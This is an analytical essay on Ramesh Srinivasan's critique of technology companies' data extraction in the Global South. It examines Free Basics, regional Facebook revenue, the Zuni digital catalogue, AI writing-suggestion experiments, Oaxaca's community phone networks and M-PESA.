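# Ramesh Srinivasan on the Global South, data extraction and technological colonialism

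## Who Ramesh Srinivasan is and what he argues

Ramesh Srinivasan is an American scholar of technology and culture and a professor of information studies at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA). He studies the divide between the few places where people design digital systems and the many where people use them. He argues that large technology companies, most of them on the American West Coast and some in China, earn money from billions of users in poorer countries while giving them almost no say over how the systems work. He also thinks that some of these users already build alternatives, and that engineers in rich countries should learn from them.

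Srinivasan's curriculum vitae (2024) lists a first degree in industrial engineering from Stanford (1998), a master's from the MIT Media Laboratory (2002) and a doctorate in design from Harvard (2005). He has worked at UCLA since 2005 and has a second affiliation there in design and media arts. Since 2015 he has directed the Digital Cultures Lab, which he founded to study, with partners abroad, how new technologies affect economies, politics and cultures.

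His doubts about his own training go back to graduate school. In *Whose Global Village?*, a two-part 2017 interview that shares its title with his first book, he told Henry Jenkins that he learned "the hard way" that innovation happens where people face constraints, not in laboratories with seemingly infinite resources. Taken literally, this is too strong, and he doesn't really hold to it. In *Telling a Different Story about Technology, with Ramesh Srinivasan*, he pointed out to Jacobi (2020) that the ARPANET, the research network from which the internet grew, started at UCLA on public money.

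He is an advocate as well as a scholar. He was a national surrogate for Bernie Sanders's 2020 presidential campaign and served on an innovation policy committee for Joe Biden. According to his UCLA faculty page, he now works with state legislators on AI regulation. Most of what he has written since 2019 combines field reports with policy proposals.

### The "global village"

The 2017 book begins: "The new technology revolution is neither global nor cross-cultural." The target is an old phrase. In the 1960s the Canadian media theorist Marshall McLuhan made the "global village" famous as a name for a world that electronic media had shrunk until everyone lived, in effect, within earshot of everyone else. Jenkins set beside it the more recent slogan that the world is flat, which the newspaper columnist Thomas Friedman popularised. (Friedman later cited Srinivasan with approval, on the need for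 a digital bill of rights.)

Part of Srinivasan's objection is factual. People in the West assume that their own experience of the internet mirrors everybody's, when access is uneven and the systems reflect the outlook of far fewer people than use them. In The Hindu's *How equal is the Internet?* he gave rough figures for 2017: about 4 billion people online, of whom some 1.8 billion used Facebook and Google, both products of one small region. Such platforms look open to all, but companies developed them "primarily by and for the Western world", as Srinivasan (2017) puts it in his summary of *Whose Global Village?*

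He also objects to the ideal itself. He told Jenkins that the phrase assumes the world wants to be "a village connected via the tools of the West", which hides the possibility that different peoples might make technology for their own purposes. In 2020 he criticised the companies' version of the idea more harshly. On a UCLA Arts podcast, which PBS SoCal's *Beyond Silicon Valley* summarises, he called the talk of platforms as public goods "a branding campaign that claims publicness, claims universality" while serving private interests.

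His best-known examples are small stories. Before a trip to Cameroon for UNESCO, he searched for the country on Google and found a page from the CIA's World Factbook, but could not find how Cameroonians talk about themselves. The story is good but is thin evidence, because one search can't distinguish a biased ranking from a shortage of local pages to rank. A search in English would also miss much of what a largely French-speaking country writes about itself.

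The book draws on fieldwork from roughly 2004 to 2013 with activists in Egypt, villagers in southern India and Native American communities, among them the Zuni of New Mexico, with whom he worked on museum records. The Dutch internet critic Geert Lovink (2017), in *Tech Anthropology Today*, complained that the book has no interview excerpts and that the few local leaders in it never speak to the reader directly. This is an awkward gap in a book about whose voices count. Srinivasan answers that he collaborates with communities rather than studying them, goes only where they invite him, and offers his partners shared authorship. Jim Enote, a Zuni museum director, is a co-author of two articles on his publication list, which supports at least the last claim.

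Srinivasan does not reject the idea of the "global village". In 2017 he said he aimed to "reimagine" it so that technology could support many belief systems at once. Two years later, in the introduction to *Beyond the Valley*, he described the "global village" as part of the internet "we were promised, but haven't yet received". This description is friendlier, perhaps partly because he wrote the book for a general audience.

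### The argument in four claims

Srinivasan doesn't number his claims, and he usually makes them all at once. Taken apart, they are these:

1. Access to foreign platforms does not by itself reduce inequality. People who already have money and power are better equipped to exploit a new tool, so they gain most from it. He was saying something close to this in 2010, when he warned Lovink (2010), in *Code and Complexity for Global Communities*, that the spread of mobile phones could distract people from the social, economic and political conditions that decide whether anyone can act on information.

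2. The platforms turn new users into income for distant owners. A project that brings a poor region online with a Western company's product enlarges that company's user base, and each new user supplies information that the company can sell or use to sell advertising.

3. The design carries its makers' assumptions. Srinivasan's example is the slogan "information wants to be free", which many Western programmers treat as obvious. Some Indigenous communities guard certain knowledge on purpose, and an archive that opens everything to everyone by default breaks their rules however well its builders meant.

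4. Users can be designers and owners instead. He means something more than clever use. In 2010 he told Lovink that creative uses of a phone leave the values embedded in the machine as they were, whereas a community that helps to design the system can change them. His later favourite case is a group of Indigenous villages in Oaxaca, Mexico, that run their own mobile phone networks.

The problems of access, income and design can each occur without the others. The problem of access, as he explains it, doesn't depend on foreigners, since a village cooperative's network would also serve its better-off members best unless the cooperative acted to prevent it. A company could earn a great deal from a platform whose design offended nobody, and a library catalogue can reflect its maker's prejudices without earning anyone money. Local ownership would therefore answer the complaint about income, but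 it might do little about design if the new owners bought their software from abroad. Srinivasan told Jenkins that "robust research" supports the claim about access, but did not name any of it there.

Srinivasan's emphasis has changed over the years. In the 2017 book he is mostly concerned with design questions, such as whose categories a database uses and who decides what an archive shows. Srinivasan (2019), in *Beyond the Valley*, gave more attention to money and ownership. He told UCLA that a main point of the book was whose agendas drive technology and "who profits" from it, and its chapters cover precarious app-based work, universal basic income and election disinformation. Only four of the twenty-five chapter titles refer to Africa or Mexico, which is few for a book about innovators around the world. Schneider (2019), reviewing it for Times Higher Education, wanted more detail on how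 anyone escapes the technology giants. The book discussed AI in a chapter on Uganda, but AI has become his main subject since February 2023, when he spoke at a UCLA town hall on ChatGPT. His *Interviews & Appearances* list for April 2025 to February 2026 includes an Al Jazeera interview on the risks of a global AI divide and a panel with the economist Yanis Varoufakis on the end of capitalism. *Beyond the Valley* remains his latest book, so his views on AI exist mainly as short answers to broadcasters and deserve less weight than the arguments he worked out at length.

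### Global South, extraction, ontology

The Global South usually means the poorer and mostly formerly colonised countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America. Srinivasan uses the term more loosely. In a January 2020 interview with Roell, *The best books on Silicon Valley*, he said that most users of Google and Facebook live across "the continents of the Global South", which he listed as Asia, Africa and South America. Taken literally, that includes Tokyo and Shanghai, and earlier in the interview he had named Shanghai as one of the places where technological power is concentrated. His examples also extend the idea to communities in the United States. He discusses Native American reservations alongside Mexican villages, and when he spoke to Jacobi he grouped neighbourhood networks in Detroit and Brooklyn with the one in Oaxaca. These places share a weak position relative to the companies that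 supply their technology. Others object to the term for their own reasons. It has spread quickly in debates on AI policy, and Radiya-Dixit and Christin, in *Moving Beyond the Term "Global South" in AI Ethics and Policy*, want to abandon it, as their title makes plain.

Data extraction is the collection of data from people who get little say over its use and little of the income from it. Srinivasan told Roell that "extraction" also covers minerals, such as coltan from Congo and lithium from Bolivia, and labour on assembly lines and in Amazon's warehouses.

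Srinivasan's hardest term is "ontology". Philosophers use it for the study of what exists. In information science it means the set of categories and relations by which a system sorts what it stores. Srinivasan applies it to people as well as machines, and in the second half of his interview with Jenkins (2017) he described ontologies as "knowledge practices". He gave Lovink the example of Aboriginal weather knowledge, in which a day can belong to several states of time at once, not only to winter, while a conventional database requires a yes or a no. A database can in fact store two seasons for one day, but someone still has to decide what the seasons are. Srinivasan proposes a "fluid ontology", a scheme of categories that community members draw up for themselves after looking together at films, recordings or writings they have made. Culture Digitally's *Book review* approves of the practice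 but questions the term, since computer scientists use "ontology" for the kind of rigid advance classification that Srinivasan wants to avoid.

A community network, the usual example of his fourth claim, is a telephone or internet network that its users own and run.

### Where he says "colonial"

Writers in this field use three similar terms. Technological colonialism is the general charge that foreign-owned technology repeats colonial patterns of taking resources and imposing ways of life. Digital colonialism is the narrower idea of foreign corporations, mainly American ones, controlling a country's software, hardware and networks, as in the work of the sociologist Michael Kwet. Data colonialism is Nick Couldry and Ulises Mejias's theory that turning human life into data for profit is a new stage of colonialism.

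Srinivasan coined none of these terms, and he uses them less than one would expect. No book, article or chapter in his 2024 publication list has "colonial" in its title. The closest entry is a 2015 plenary at Villanova University titled "Communication and Postcolonial Justice". He does know the literature. The title of a 2010 article on museums borrows the term "contact zones" from Mary Louise Pratt, who used it for places where cultures meet on very unequal terms, often under colonial rule. But in interviews the other person often brings up the word "colonial". In 2010 Lovink described the rewriting of databases as "a post-colonial act", and Srinivasan replied with an account of hierarchies and binary logic. In 2017 Lovink called internet.org, Facebook's scheme to bring the rural poor online, neo-colonial.

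In that second conversation, though, Srinivasan did use a related word, telling Lovink that the Zuni were "not just historically colonized" but now face "new forms of coloniality online". Coloniality is a term from Latin American theory for patterns of power and knowledge that outlast colonial rule, and Srinivasan says he is in regular dialogue with Walter Mignolo, one of its main theorists. He was describing the misrepresentation of one people, not a business model.

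In the foreword to Srinivasan's *Beyond the Valley*, the media theorist Douglas Rushkoff traces Silicon Valley's habits to the era of the British East India Company. Srinivasan writes in his introduction about privately owned digital "fences" and "walls", and asks who has power over the design of devices and who profits from them.

His fullest statement came a few months later, to Roell. He complained that people in the technology industry ignore the brilliance of billions of people, especially in the Global South, or see them as passive users whom "our technology will liberate". He called that attitude "patronizing at best and colonial at worst". Here he applies the word "colonial" to a belief about other people, something like the old civilising mission, more than to the taking of data. When he turned to the data a little later, he said that some people call this digital colonialism and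 added, "I try not to use that language". His reasons were that it is "not quite so simple as mapping" and that it gives no "pathway out".

The first reason is unclear. He may mean that power over today's platforms doesn't follow the geography of the old empires, which would fit his inclusion of Beijing in his list of powerful places. The second is easier to follow, since he had told Roell earlier that he appreciated the many books that start and end with critique of Silicon Valley, but that his own focused on what people can do next. He then called "it" an appropriate term just after mentioning Shoshana Zuboff's *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism*, so it's hard to tell whether he was approving her phrase or the one he had said he avoids.

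In discussing AI, he has mostly kept to the terms "surveillance" and "extraction". In early 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek startled investors with a cheap language model, he commented on data protection in remarks reported in UCLA's news item *Ramesh Srinivasan*. He said that Chinese platforms are "completely built upon the surveillance and extraction of data" and that many American platforms do much the same. The users he was worried about included Americans.

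## How value is taken and how values are built in

When Srinivasan accuses platforms of extraction, he is referring to several steps, and he has described different ones to different interviewers. A company offers a service free or at a very low price, and people who lacked such a service sign up. The company records what they do and uses the records to sell advertising or train AI models. The income goes to owners in another country, and the users have no say in any of this. The case for any one of these steps can be weak even if the case for the others is sound.

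Srinivasan is most specific about data, which he called "the oil of the new economy" in a 2017 interview with The Hindu. Companies gather traces of people from cards, sensors, cameras and web use, combine them, and use the result to shape what each person sees. He told PBS SoCal that feeds are "computationally designed to lock our attention in" and called for a crackdown on data brokers. This conflates two businesses. Data brokers sell records about people, while Facebook mostly keeps its records and sells advertisers the chance to reach the people in them, so it needs attention as well as data. In 2019 he told UCLA that the companies answer only to their shareholders and make a private profit from a public experience.

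In early 2025 he extended the account to AI, saying in the BBC remarks that UCLA reported that companies train all large language models on "our personal data", with little transparency outside the European Union. "Our" seems to mean everyone with an internet connection. He didn't claim there that the Global South supplies an outsized share of the training material. That would be hard to argue for text, since English and a few other languages of rich countries dominate the web.

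### Free Basics

The chain is easiest to follow in Free Basics, Facebook's scheme to give people in poorer countries free access to a small part of the internet. The scheme fits Srinivasan's argument closely, but he has said less about it than one might expect. He didn't mention it when he spoke to The Hindu, an Indian newspaper, about a year after India banned it. He doesn't name it in the published extract from the introduction to *Beyond the Valley* either, though he complains there of "walled gardens", a phrase critics often used for Free Basics.

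*Access granted*, by the Stanford researcher Nothias (2020), is the fullest history of the scheme. It began in 2013 as Internet.org, with a paper in which Facebook's founder, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that serving the next few billion people might not be profitable "for a very long time, if ever". Its app opened in Zambia in July 2014 with the mobile operator Airtel. Customers could use 13 services without paying for data, including Facebook, Google, Wikipedia, a maternal health site and a local job portal. The operator paid for the traffic, and text-only pages kept that cost low. Facebook told operators that people who had tried some of the internet would start paying for the rest, an idea Zuckerberg's interviewer called a "gateway drug" on stage at an industry congress.

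There is good evidence that the scheme let Facebook collect data. In 2017, activists at Global Voices, an international network of bloggers and digital rights campaigners, pointed out that it made Facebook almost an internet provider. Facebook could collect metadata on everything people did inside Free Basics, whether or not they had logged in to Facebook. It is less clear what the company did with the metadata. Nothias suggests that it may have fed the planning tools that Facebook later offered to network operators. Ellery Biddle, the advocacy director of Global Voices, also objected to the content. No Tech Magazine's *Digital Colonialism* (2017) quotes her as saying that the scheme turns the user into a "mostly passive consumer of mostly western corporate content".

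I would expect the weak link to be the data, but it is actually the new users.

Facebook claimed that Internet.org had brought 40 million people online by November 2016 and almost 100 million by 2018. It also said that about 40 percent of Free Basics users started paying for data within a month, according to an article on the website of India's Centre for Internet & Society. But Fortune (2016) reported that the vast majority of users in India were already online and just wanted free data. If so, the scheme in India mostly gave Facebook more time with existing internet users. Facebook did not publish the usage figures that could show whether this was the case.

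India's telecom regulator suspended Facebook's Free Basics in December 2015. On 8 February 2016 it banned all differential pricing of data, meaning any plan whose price depends on which sites the customer visits, with exceptions for emergencies and closed networks. The regulator had received over 2.4 million submissions, and 1.35 million messages came from Facebook users who had clicked on a ready-made letter of support. It accused Facebook of turning a consultation into an "orchestrated poll".

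Gurumurthy and Chami (2016) set out the regulator's reasons for the ban in *Internet governance as 'ideology in practice'*. The regulator argued that people who have never used the internet can't judge what the free version leaves out, and that disclosure rules wouldn't help because people come to understand the internet only by using it. It also noted that internet users produce content as well as consume it. Neither reason concerns the taking of data. Some campaigners did appeal to anti-colonial feeling, and the Facebook board member Marc Andreessen helped them by tweeting after the ban that anti-colonialism had been economically catastrophic for India. But the main campaign, Save the Internet, drew heavily on technology entrepreneurs, and Gurumurthy and Chami place it closer to a free-market view of the internet than to a redistributive one. The ban also left Facebook free to collect data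 from Indians who paid for their own connections. It is therefore better evidence for Srinivasan's worry about who controls what poor users can see than for his worry about income.

Free Basics kept growing in Africa. Nothias didn't trust Facebook's poorly maintained list of countries, so he used a virtual private network to load the Free Basics page as if from nearly every country on the continent. He found it live in 28 of them in July 2019, and counted 32 that had offered it at some point. Protest was rare, partly because Facebook had courted civil society, for instance by helping 100 organisations put their own services on the platform. Activists also had more urgent opponents in governments, which restricted internet access during about a third of sub-Saharan elections between 2014 and 2016. Egypt reportedly banned Free Basics because Facebook refused to let the state spy on its users.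 Research ICT Africa, an influential think tank, even defended free-data offers where they helped smaller operators compete. This doesn't make the scheme benign, but it suggests that these activists didn't see foreign ownership as the main danger.

### What a user is worth

Meta, Facebook's parent company, last published revenue per Facebook user by region for the final quarter of 2023. After that, according to Statista, Meta stopped reporting Facebook's user numbers.

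| Region | Monthly users (millions) | Revenue ($ millions) | Revenue per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States and Canada | 272 | 18,585 | $68.44 |
| Europe | 408 | 9,441 | $23.14 |
| Asia-Pacific | 1,367 | 7,512 | $5.52 |
| Rest of World | 1,018 | 4,573 | $4.50 |

Rest of World means Africa, Latin America and the Middle East. Asia-Pacific includes Japan and Australia as well as India, so the two lower rows only roughly represent the Global South. Meta calculates revenue per user by dividing a region's revenue by the average of its user numbers at the start and end of the quarter. The revenue includes Instagram's, but the user count covers only Facebook and Messenger, so the results are somewhat inflated in every region.

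A user in North America brought in about 15 times as much revenue as one in the Rest of World region. The regions in the two lower rows account for 78 percent of users and 30 percent of revenue. If extraction means that Facebook gets most of its revenue from the Global South, these figures contradict it. They also undermine the comparison with oil. A barrel sells for much the same price wherever it comes from, but data about someone's tastes is worth only what advertisers will pay to reach that person, which depends on what the person can spend.

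A weaker version of the claim holds. In 2023 the Rest of World brought in about $15.9 billion, and its revenue per user grew by 20 percent, twice the North American rate. The gap between these regions would also be much smaller as a share of what people earn, because incomes differ enormously. But revenue isn't profit, and users get a service in return. Srinivasan concedes in *Beyond the Valley* that the companies have "without question, created value for their billions of users".

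Advertising income can't have been the immediate reason for Free Basics. Business Fights Poverty's *A "Like" for Mark Zuckerberg* put India's share of Facebook's expected advertising revenue for 2015 at no more than $122 million out of $16.3 billion, or under one percent. Facebook seems to have been investing in its market position. Its director of product partnerships said of Africa that the company wanted to "get out in front of it early". In 2014 it had paid $19 billion for WhatsApp, or about $42 for each of its roughly 450 million users. That is more than two and a half years of revenue from a Rest of World user at 2023 rates. Internal documents show that Facebook had been tracking WhatsApp's traffic, which was 8.2 billion messages a day compared with 3.5 billion on Facebook's own Messenger. Revenue per user doesn't measure the gain from owning the service people already use to talk to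 each other.

Meta's regional figures also leave out AI, because they don't count the value of a post that helps to train a model or the work of people who label data for low wages. *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2024) repeats a charge from earlier scholarship that companies use data from low-paid workers in non-Western regions to build models that then serve those regions badly. For AI, this is probably a stronger form of the extraction claim than one about advertising, though it concerns wages and working conditions more than users.

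### What a catalogue can hold

Srinivasan developed his argument about imposed values by studying museum catalogues, years before he wrote about Silicon Valley's profits. In *Digital Museums and Diverse Cultural Knowledges*, Srinivasan, Boast and colleagues (2009) trace the problem to two decisions. The first is which fields make up a record, such as object type, date of creation and dimensions. The second is the vocabulary, or the terms a cataloguer may enter in each field, which often comes from an international standard.

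Suppose a museum cataloguer can record a painted jar as "jar", with a date and a height. If there is no field for the occasion on which people used it, or for who may speak about it, the cataloguer has to leave that knowledge out or put it in a notes box that nobody searches. Similarly, if the software has only "staff" and "public" access, a curator can't reserve an entry for people whose standing in their community entitles them to read it.

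The 2009 article acknowledges that museums have reasons to accept this. Shared standards let them search one another's collections and help with the problem of different people using different words for the same thing. But the standards also leave people outside the expert consensus with no voice in the record, and every museum that adopts them copies the prejudices of those who wrote them. Museums do invite Indigenous people to write labels or speak at exhibitions, but the catalogue remains unchanged after the exhibition closes.

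### The Zuni catalogue

The Zuni project tried to change the catalogue itself. It was based at the A:shiwi A:wan Museum and Heritage Center, which Enote directed. A 1990 US law known as NAGPRA requires many museums to tell tribes which ancestral remains and sacred objects they hold. According to the Native American news outlet ICT, tribal museums first received stacks of paper catalogues, then floppy disks, then CDs, then online access. Better access made the mistakes easier to see. Enote's staff found misidentified items, asked Zuni people about particular objects, and compared their answers with the museums' descriptions. Enote called the differences "astonishing".

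In *Diverse Knowledges and Contact Zones within the Digital Museum*, Srinivasan, Becvar and colleagues observed how several groups of local experts responded to objects from several museums. They found a disconnect between how the museums recorded the objects and what the experts knew of them from experience.

The Zuni museum then built a system that brought together more than 10,000 Zuni items from different collections and let its staff add commentary and audio recordings. Contributors included collections in Cambridge, Osaka and Denver, and the American Museum of Natural History in New York joined later. Zuni museum staff and several religious leaders spent five days there adding context and stories to textiles, pottery and other objects. In *Designing Technology to Support Non-Western Community Knowledge*, Srinivasan calls the project Amidolanne, Zuni for "rainbow", and says it treats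 the voices of the Zuni, archaeologists and curators as "sovereign" instead of filtering them through existing standards.

This story mixes two different faults. Misidentifying an object is an ordinary error that a curator can correct without changing any of the record's fields. The record also has no place for a certain kind of knowledge, and only this second fault supports the claim about ontologies. The project members don't quite agree on the philosophy. The 2009 article lists the idea that truth is relative to a community among the assumptions of current museum studies, but Enote wanted to "set the record straight", which makes sense only if some records are wrong. The result was also more modest than the theory, since by Enote's description the new catalogue keeps the museums' identifications and adds Zuni voices beside them. The published findings come from people who took part in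 the project, so they are better evidence that the gap exists than of how large it is.

Access was the harder problem, because Zuni religious societies hold knowledge that only initiated members are entitled to have. A member can do harm by telling it to the wrong person, even another Zuni. Museums that digitise their collections, however, usually treat every additional viewer as a gain. Adding Zuni voices could make matters worse, because a religious leader who explains what an object is for may put knowledge that needs guarding into the database. To make the record fuller and still protect this knowledge, a system must let the community decide, entry by entry, what to share outside the community.

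In its plan, reprinted in Museum Anthropology Blog's *Digital Heritage Projects with Indigenous Peoples, continued* (2012), the project promised to consider "cultural protocols", the community's own rules. Srinivasan, Enote and colleagues (2009), in *Critical and reflective uses of new media technologies in tribal museums*, advise tribal museums to be critical about digital access and to let social and cultural factors shape the design. Srinivasan described another solution to Jenkins, a system that acts as a "catalyst" for people to meet and share what they know instead of storing that knowledge. This protects the knowledge but leaves the museum's own record about as sparse as before.

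### AI writing tools

A language model has no list of fields that anyone could inspect or rewrite. Its makers' assumptions, if present, appear as defaults in what it suggests. Two controlled experiments have tested whether such defaults change how people write. Srinivasan's own argument about design rests on projects that predate these tools, not on these experiments.

Agarwal and colleagues recruited 60 Indians and 58 Americans online and asked each to write four short pieces in English, about a favourite food, a public figure, a festival, and a request to a boss for leave. Some writers, chosen at random, received autocomplete suggestions from OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o. The first food it suggested was always pizza or sushi, and the first festival was always Christmas. Indian and American texts were more alike with suggestions than without, scoring 0.54 rather than 0.48 on a scale where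 1 means identical in content and style. A simple classifier correctly guessed the writer's country for 83 percent of leave requests written without AI and 60 percent of those written with it. Indians who wrote about Diwali without suggestions mentioned the worship of the goddess Laxmi, while those who had suggestions wrote more about lights, sweets and family gatherings.

AI moved Indian writers slightly towards American style. Agarwal and colleagues compared assisted Indians with unassisted Americans, then the reverse, and found standardised effects of 0.22 and 0.12. Americans also wrote more like one another with AI, so part of the change is a drift towards the model's own bland style. The similarity tests count the same essays in many pairs, which makes the results look more certain than a sample of 118 people can justify. What people chose to write about also changed little. Indians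 chose Christmas in 3 of 24 essays without AI and 5 of 36 with it.

Sakai, Shoda and colleagues (2026) used newer models and reversed the question in *AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email*. They had 86 Japanese and 89 American employees write three emails to a boss in their own language, one alone, one with a direct AI draft and one with an indirect, apologetic AI draft. They counted markers of indirectness and politeness per 100 words. The direct draft shifted Japanese writers by 3.70 markers, compared with 0.23 for the apologetic one. The apologetic draft had the larger effect on Americans, shifting them by 4.90 markers, compared with 0.53 for the direct one.

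So the influence runs in both directions and doesn't require a colonial past. It also follows almost automatically from how much of the draft people keep. On average, between 87 and 95 percent of the words in the final emails came from the draft, so a draft in an unfamiliar style will change a person's writing a lot. The experimenters chose the drafts for maximum contrast, so the results don't show which way an ordinary assistant would shift someone's writing. More reassuringly, Sakai and colleagues found that all three models they tried wrote more indirectly when prompted in Japanese than in English, so a Japanese employee may already get a draft that suits the office. But prompting in English doesn't identify a writer as Indian, and in the earlier experiment GPT-4o offered Indian suggestions only once the writer had typed something recognisably Indian.

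## The locally designed alternatives and what became of them

Srinivasan responds to both complaints, about who earns the money and whose assumptions go into the design, by arguing that communities should own and design their own systems. He supports this mostly with examples. Some have held up better than others, and some were never as local as he makes them sound.

### Village phone networks in Oaxaca

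The example Srinivasan knows best is Telecomunicaciones Indígenas Comunitarias (TIC), an association of Indigenous villages in the mountains of Oaxaca. He was already working there in 2017, when he told Lovink that he and the media scholar Lisa Parks called such efforts "network sovereignty".

The idea came partly from outside the villages. Peter Bloom, an American who had worked on small rural phone networks in Nigeria, and Erick Huerta, a lawyer with experience in telecoms policy, founded a non-profit called Rhizomatica in 2009. Two years later they met two residents of Talea de Castro, a mostly Zapotec village of 2,400 people. The anthropologist Roberto González, who has visited Talea since 1994, tells the story in SAPIENS's *Why a Mexican Village's DIY Cellphone Network Matters*. Villagers had asked América Móvil, Mexico's largest telecoms company, for mobile service, but its executives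 said the village was too small and remote to be profitable. The village assembly then voted to spend 400,000 pesos of municipal money, about $30,000, on its own network. The network went live in March 2013 and had more than 700 subscribers within weeks.

The equipment is simple. A village puts up an antenna and a base station the size of a suitcase, which connects phones within range to one another. Calls to anywhere else cost little because they travel over the internet, through a deal with a local provider. In the Internet Society's *The Fight For Telephony* (2016), Bloom said that calls that used to cost a dollar a minute now cost one or two cents. One installation can handle about 500 users.

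Each village pays for and owns its equipment. Its assembly decides who runs the network and what to do with any surplus, according to *Community Cellular Networks in Oaxaca, Mexico* (2019), TIC's entry for a prize run by the ITU, the UN's telecoms agency. TIC provides technical and legal help. *In Oaxaca, an Unlikely Union Between Hackers and Indigenous Peoples*, an extract adapted from Srinivasan's *Beyond the Valley*, gives the price as 42 pesos a month, or about $2. Most of that stays in the village to pay for internet access, electricity and labour.

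Local ownership extends only to the village network, though. TIC's prize entry describes three layers: the community runs the local network, a local company carries the traffic out, and a global company provides the backbone. Srinivasan notes that even calls within Mexico often pass through servers in the United States. González mentions in CASTAC's *Connectedness in a Time of Pandemic* that the base station in Talea came from Range Networks, a Silicon Valley firm.

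Srinivasan gives two figures for TIC's size, which measure different things. He writes that it has set up networks in "at least 63 indigenous communities", and a few paragraphs later that the collective includes fourteen towns. According to the prize entry, 14 communities operated networks, and the signal from those networks reached 63 localities. González later gives figures of about 70 communities and 4,000 users, and the 70 are probably also localities reached by the signal.

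The 14 networks had 3,500 users, an average of 250 each. At 42 pesos per user, that brought in about $7,000 a month, which might keep the antennas running but would hardly cover the pay of TIC's eight employees too. The number of networks may also have been falling. Bloom said in December 2016 that Rhizomatica had helped 19 communities set up a network. If both counts are right, at least five of those communities had closed their networks or left TIC by the time of the prize entry.

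The law was a bigger obstacle than the technology, because carriers already held most of the radio spectrum. In July 2016 the regulator, the Federal Telecommunications Institute (IFT), gave TIC two licences, which Global Voices reported as the first in Mexico's history for "social indigenous use". They allowed TIC to operate in at least 356 municipalities across five states. TIC's own antennas have never come close to covering that territory.

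Before going ahead in a village, Bloom's team at Rhizomatica also asked whether the community had the money, the skills and the support of all its residents. This was sensible, but it meant the networks went to places that were already well organised. Srinivasan's complaint about access, that new tools help those who are already better off, applies here too, though less strongly.

### What happened in Talea

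Movistar, one of Mexico's three big carriers, arrived in Talea a few years after the village network opened. By 2019 most villagers had switched to it. According to González, they switched mainly for mobile data. The village network was 2G, which was good for calls and texts, but people wanted to use the internet on smartphones. They also liked having a famous brand.

Some villagers and politicians also accused the young couple who had led the project of mismanaging its money, and González writes that state legislators set out to destroy the network. It's hard to say how much this conflict mattered compared with the lack of data. Movistar now has a local monopoly, and it routes calls over the internet much as the villagers did.

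Srinivasan introduces Talea as the first town to join but doesn't say what happened there later. He writes that even if a carrier like Movistar did offer service to Indigenous communities, it would probably charge several times the city price. Movistar had in fact come to Talea, and most of the village had signed up. González doesn't give Movistar's prices, so Srinivasan may have been right about the cost. If he was, people thought mobile data was worth the higher price.

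In the neighbouring state of Puebla, a community radio station and the Tosepan union of cooperatives put up a 2G antenna in 2020, then paused the project when the carrier Telcel arrived with 4G, according to El Cronista's *La comunidad indígena que desafía a las grandes telefónicas*. In both places the community network showed that people wanted service where companies had seen no market, then lost to a carrier with newer technology. The villages did get connected, which may still be a success, though not the kind Srinivasan had in mind.

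González remains optimistic, mostly because of the assemblies. He reports that some villages have restricted mobile phone use, for instance by setting a minimum age, which did not require them to own the network.

### Renting the network

TIC saw the problem with 2G, and in 2021 Programa FRIDA, a Latin American fund for internet projects, backed TIC's plan for a community 4G system built from open-source software and reused hardware. But the service TIC launched in 2022 is a mobile virtual network operator, which sells phone service under its own name over another operator's antennas.

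The antennas belong to the network of Altán Redes, a wholesale company whose main shareholder is now the Mexican state. Altán can't sell to the public, so it rents capacity to operators like TIC. Local groups, or "nodes", sign up customers, help them with problems and put the profits into a community fund. The nodes include a school in Oaxaca, municipal representatives, community radio stations and some urban collectives. Tosepan came back this way too, with an operator called Wiki Katat whose customers can also use their phones in the United States and Canada.

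APC's *Telephone services in human colors* (2026) reports on a meeting of the nodes in Puebla in September 2026, when there were more than 50 sales points. Participants worried that their calls and data travel over another operator's network, and that nothing guarantees the model will survive. Some nodes make a small profit, but others are run by volunteers in their spare time, often unpaid. The report counts sales points rather than subscribers, so it doesn't show whether TIC has grown since Srinivasan's visit.

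TIC has kept some of its own equipment. The regulator's *Resolución que emite el Pleno del Instituto Federal de Telecomunicaciones* (2024) allowed it to move both ends of a 32-kilometre microwave link, under a licence that lasts until 2036. Still, the virtual operator gives up much of what Srinivasan admired. Its users get mobile data and national coverage, and the community keeps the customer relationship and any profit, but it no longer designs or controls the network that carries the calls.

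Mexico's new telecoms law favours the old model over the new one. The Cámara de Diputados' *Ley en Materia de Telecomunicaciones y Radiodifusión* (2025) lets an Indigenous group get spectrum without an auction for a renewable term of up to 15 years. The group has to document only its technical capacity, the regulator must help with the application, and the group pays nothing for the licence or the use of the frequencies. In exchange, it may not operate for profit or share its spectrum with third parties, so TIC couldn't raise money by letting a commercial carrier use its frequencies.

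These terms are generous for a village that wants its own antenna, but they do little for a virtual operator, whose main network cost is presumably what it pays Altán. The law also replaced the autonomous IFT with a commission inside the government's digital agency. The commission formally has technical independence, but a future government could probably influence it more easily than it could have influenced the IFT.

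### M-PESA

M-PESA, which lets people send money by mobile phone, is vastly bigger than TIC. Srinivasan presents it as Kenyan innovation, but it began at Vodafone in Britain, whose managers developed it with nearly £1 million from the British government's aid department and a matching sum from the company. Vodafone's Kenyan affiliate, Safaricom, launched it in 2007. Vodafone had designed the pilot for repaying small loans, but the Kenyans who tried it started sending money to each other instead. This was an important contribution by users, though Srinivasan usually asks for more than that.

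His 2019 figure of more than 100 million M-PESA users was far too high. The service's operators did not announce that they had reached 50 million active customers, across seven African countries, until September 2021.

Its ownership doesn't fit his argument well either. For years Vodafone and its South African subsidiary Vodacom held about 40 percent of Safaricom, the Kenyan state held 35 percent, and other investors held the rest. In December 2025 Vodacom agreed to buy another 15 percent from the state and 5 percent from its parent company, in a deal that would give it a majority.

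M-PESA may nevertheless have done more for poor people than anything else on Srinivasan's list. In the journal Science in 2016, the economists Tavneet Suri and William Jack estimated that it had lifted 2 percent of Kenyan households, or 194,000, out of poverty. They surveyed households repeatedly between 2008 and 2014 and compared those that had gained many M-PESA agents nearby in the early years with those that had gained few. The comparison works only if agents didn't choose places that were about to prosper anyway. Suri and Jack checked for this as well as they could, but the agents' locations were not randomly assigned.

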